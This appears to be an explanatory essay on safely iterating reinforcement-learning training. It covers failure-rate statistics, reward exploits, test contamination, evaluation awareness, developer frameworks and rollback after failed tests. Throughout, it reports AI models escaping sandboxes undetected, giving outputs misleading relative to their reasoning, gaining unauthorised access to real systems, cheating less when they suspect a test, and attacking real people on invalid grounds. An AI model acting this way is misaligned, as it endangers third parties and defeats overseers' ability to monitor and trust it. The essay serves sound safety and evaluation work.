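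A monitor that checks only a model's actions, not its reasoning, also has weaknesses. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, in simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can do). In the least protected of these, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

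A developer could run the same kind of maths test after every round. If a policy can solve harder and harder problems without written working, its reasoning text becomes a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. The developer could also give the reasoning text to the original reference policy and see whether that policy can follow it to the same answer. Neither check would expose reasoning that is readable but false.

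Developers can catch a different fault by comparing a model's reasoning with its final output. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning. A developer who read only the outputs would have missed this.

### How many trials a step needs

If a policy has a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

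Suppose each policy will do one important job, such as deciding whether to approve its successor, and the developer accepts a total risk of 1% over 20 steps. Dividing the risk equally allows each policy a failure rate of 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 trials without a failure per step. If the developer wants 95% confidence in all 20 results together, each test needs 99.75% confidence, which takes about 12,000 such trials per step, or 240,000 in total.

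A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. One with a failure rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, has a 55% chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure and a 30% chance of completing 12,000. The developer could instead plan a test of about 9,500 trials that allows one failure. This gives the same 95% confidence for a single step as 6,000 trials without a failure, and raises this policy's chance of passing from 55% to 75%. The developer has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because adding trials to a failed test until it passes invalidates the stated confidence.

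The calculation also depends on what counts as a job. A policy that fails 0.05% of the time and answers a million requests will fail about 500 times.

In the three-response example, 1,000 samples drawn after round 1 will not include the exploit about half the time. Finding no exploit would show only that its rate is below 0.3%, and one more round raises the rate to 0.33%. With β = 1 and scores from 0 to 2, a single round can make a response up to 7.4 times as likely, so a rate just under 0.3% in the current policy could rise to about 2.2% in the next. The developer therefore has to test again after every round.

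The developer can look for exploits of the score with less human labour by drawing 30,000 responses from the original policy, ranking them by proxy reward, and asking people to read only the few that score highest. In the example, this has a 95% chance of finding the exploit. The method works because repeated training favours whatever scores highest. It misses harmful responses with ordinary scores, so the developer still needs random trials to bound the overall failure rate.

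### Situations that tests rarely include

These bounds hold only if the trials resemble the situations in which the policy will be used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

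Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this scan missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts from many sources found no others as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, so 12,000 trials of this kind would have only a 23% chance of including one. In the larger collection, the rate is about one in 120 million, and 12,000 random trials would almost certainly miss the problem. The failures depended on a combination of circumstances that nobody had intended to create. Developers can search for such combinations deliberately, but they then test only the cases they thought of, and the 3/n bound no longer describes ordinary use.

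Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

### Tests that become targets

A held-out test becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a policy and compares each with the current policy on 1,000 requests. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the highest-scoring version will look about 3 points better than it is. Picking the highest scorer is best-of-n sampling applied to whole policies, and it favours any version that exploits an error in the test.

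Repairs can distort a test more severely. If the developer trains a policy on the cases it failed and then repeats the test, a pass may mean only that the policy has learned those cases. The developer can reduce this problem by using half of the failures for the repair and keeping the other half for the next test. Each repair leaves fewer unused cases, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers contamination and "Goodharting" in its review of the training process. Goodharting refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target.

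### Models that recognise tests

UK AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. In its December 2026 results, UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this may not behave differently, but its good behaviour in the test is harder to interpret.

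Anthropic's assessment from November 2026 has the same difficulty. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But Mythos 5.2's output also more often included suspicions that it was being tested than the output of other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the test.

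Anthropic also looked for unstated awareness of being tested. An investigator used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

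*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured one such effect. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, cheated 34% of the time in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the comparison in only one environment.

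If a test that the policy recognised understated failures by the same factor of about five, a developer who wanted a failure rate below 0.05% in real use would have to show one below 0.01% in the test. That would take about 30,000 trials without a failure for a single step. But the factor could be larger than five. If a policy always behaves well when it recognises a test, no number of recognised trials will show how it behaves otherwise. Repeated testing can also favour such policies, because it rejects those that misbehave openly and keeps those that misbehave only when they think they are not being tested.

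One remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that imitates real working environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models could tell evaluation from deployment. Developers can also tell the policy that it is being tested and measure how much its behaviour changes. A large change is a reason to reject the policy even if it passes every other test.

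Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model believes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

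### What published frameworks require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing severe risks, ties much of the company's reporting to dates and releases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. A developer that moved the reference policy once a week could move it 13 to 26 times between two risk reports.

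Other checks apply between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment, and monitoring and sandboxing during training. It also acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. These measures can catch a policy that gets worse during training, but they are less strict than a fixed acceptance test for every new reference.

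A review is also hard to use as a stopping rule if nobody has stated what result would fail. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the latest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold and doubts that a series of small comparisons will catch a sudden advance.

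Regulators have not settled the matter either. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices. The institute plans to work with developers on technical standards and does not seek to impose its own requirements.

### Responding to a failed test

A developer whose new policy fails its test can go back to an earlier policy, interpolate between the two, take a smaller step, collect new labels or stop. The table shows the results of several of these options if the three-response policy fails after round 5. "Relabel" means a new reward model gives the exploit a score of −2 and one more round follows with β = 1. Interpolation here averages the log-probabilities of the two policies.

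| Response | Exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the round 5 policy | 12% | −0.40 |
| Roll back to round 3 | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Interpolate halfway to the original | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| Roll back to round 3 and take a half-size step | 2.5% | 0.51 |
| Relabel and continue from round 5 | 0.7% | 0.90 |
| Roll back to round 3 and relabel | 0.09% | 0.85 |

A smaller step does not help here because the reward is wrong, but it does help when a step moves the policy too far for measurements made before it to remain accurate. In the earlier example of a two-sentence reply, making each change one time in six gained nothing, while making each change one time in twelve gained 0.08. To tell which problem has occurred, the developer can return to the previous policy and retry the step at half the size. If the held-out score now rises, the original step was too large. If it still falls, the developer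 needs new labels.

After relabelling, continuing from round 5 gives a slightly higher average reward than rolling back, because the good response is already common by round 5. But continuing leaves the exploit about eight times as frequent as rolling back does, and it relies on training solving the next round exactly. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, badly over-optimised policies did not recover even with new reward models, so rolling back is safer when a fault is serious.

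Interpolation keeps some of the progress from the failed policy and is most useful after a mild failure. The blend is a new policy, so it needs its own test. Wolf and colleagues suspect that, given more rounds, interpolation could match or beat restarting from the initial model, especially with larger reward models that are harder to exploit. They tested only four rounds, so this remains a guess.

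Rolling back only the policy may not be enough, so the developer should also restore the matching reference and optimizer state. The developer should also avoid training later policies to imitate the failed policy's outputs, because those outputs can pass on hidden traits. They are still useful to labellers. After round 5, one response in eight uses the exploit, so a few dozen samples will include several examples.

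A developer should stop when another round would add risk that they can no longer measure or correct. This happens when the same exploit returns after relabelling, which suggests that the labellers cannot recognise it. It also happens when the policy behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. A developer should also stop when the risk budget for the whole process runs out.

A developer may reasonably stop even when every test has passed. In the three-response example with a corrected reward, the true reward reaches 0.86 at round 4, and the next three rounds add only about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. Each of those rounds would still need thousands of trials and use up part of the risk budget. The developer can keep using the last accepted policy and resume if better labels or a stronger overseer make another step worthwhile.
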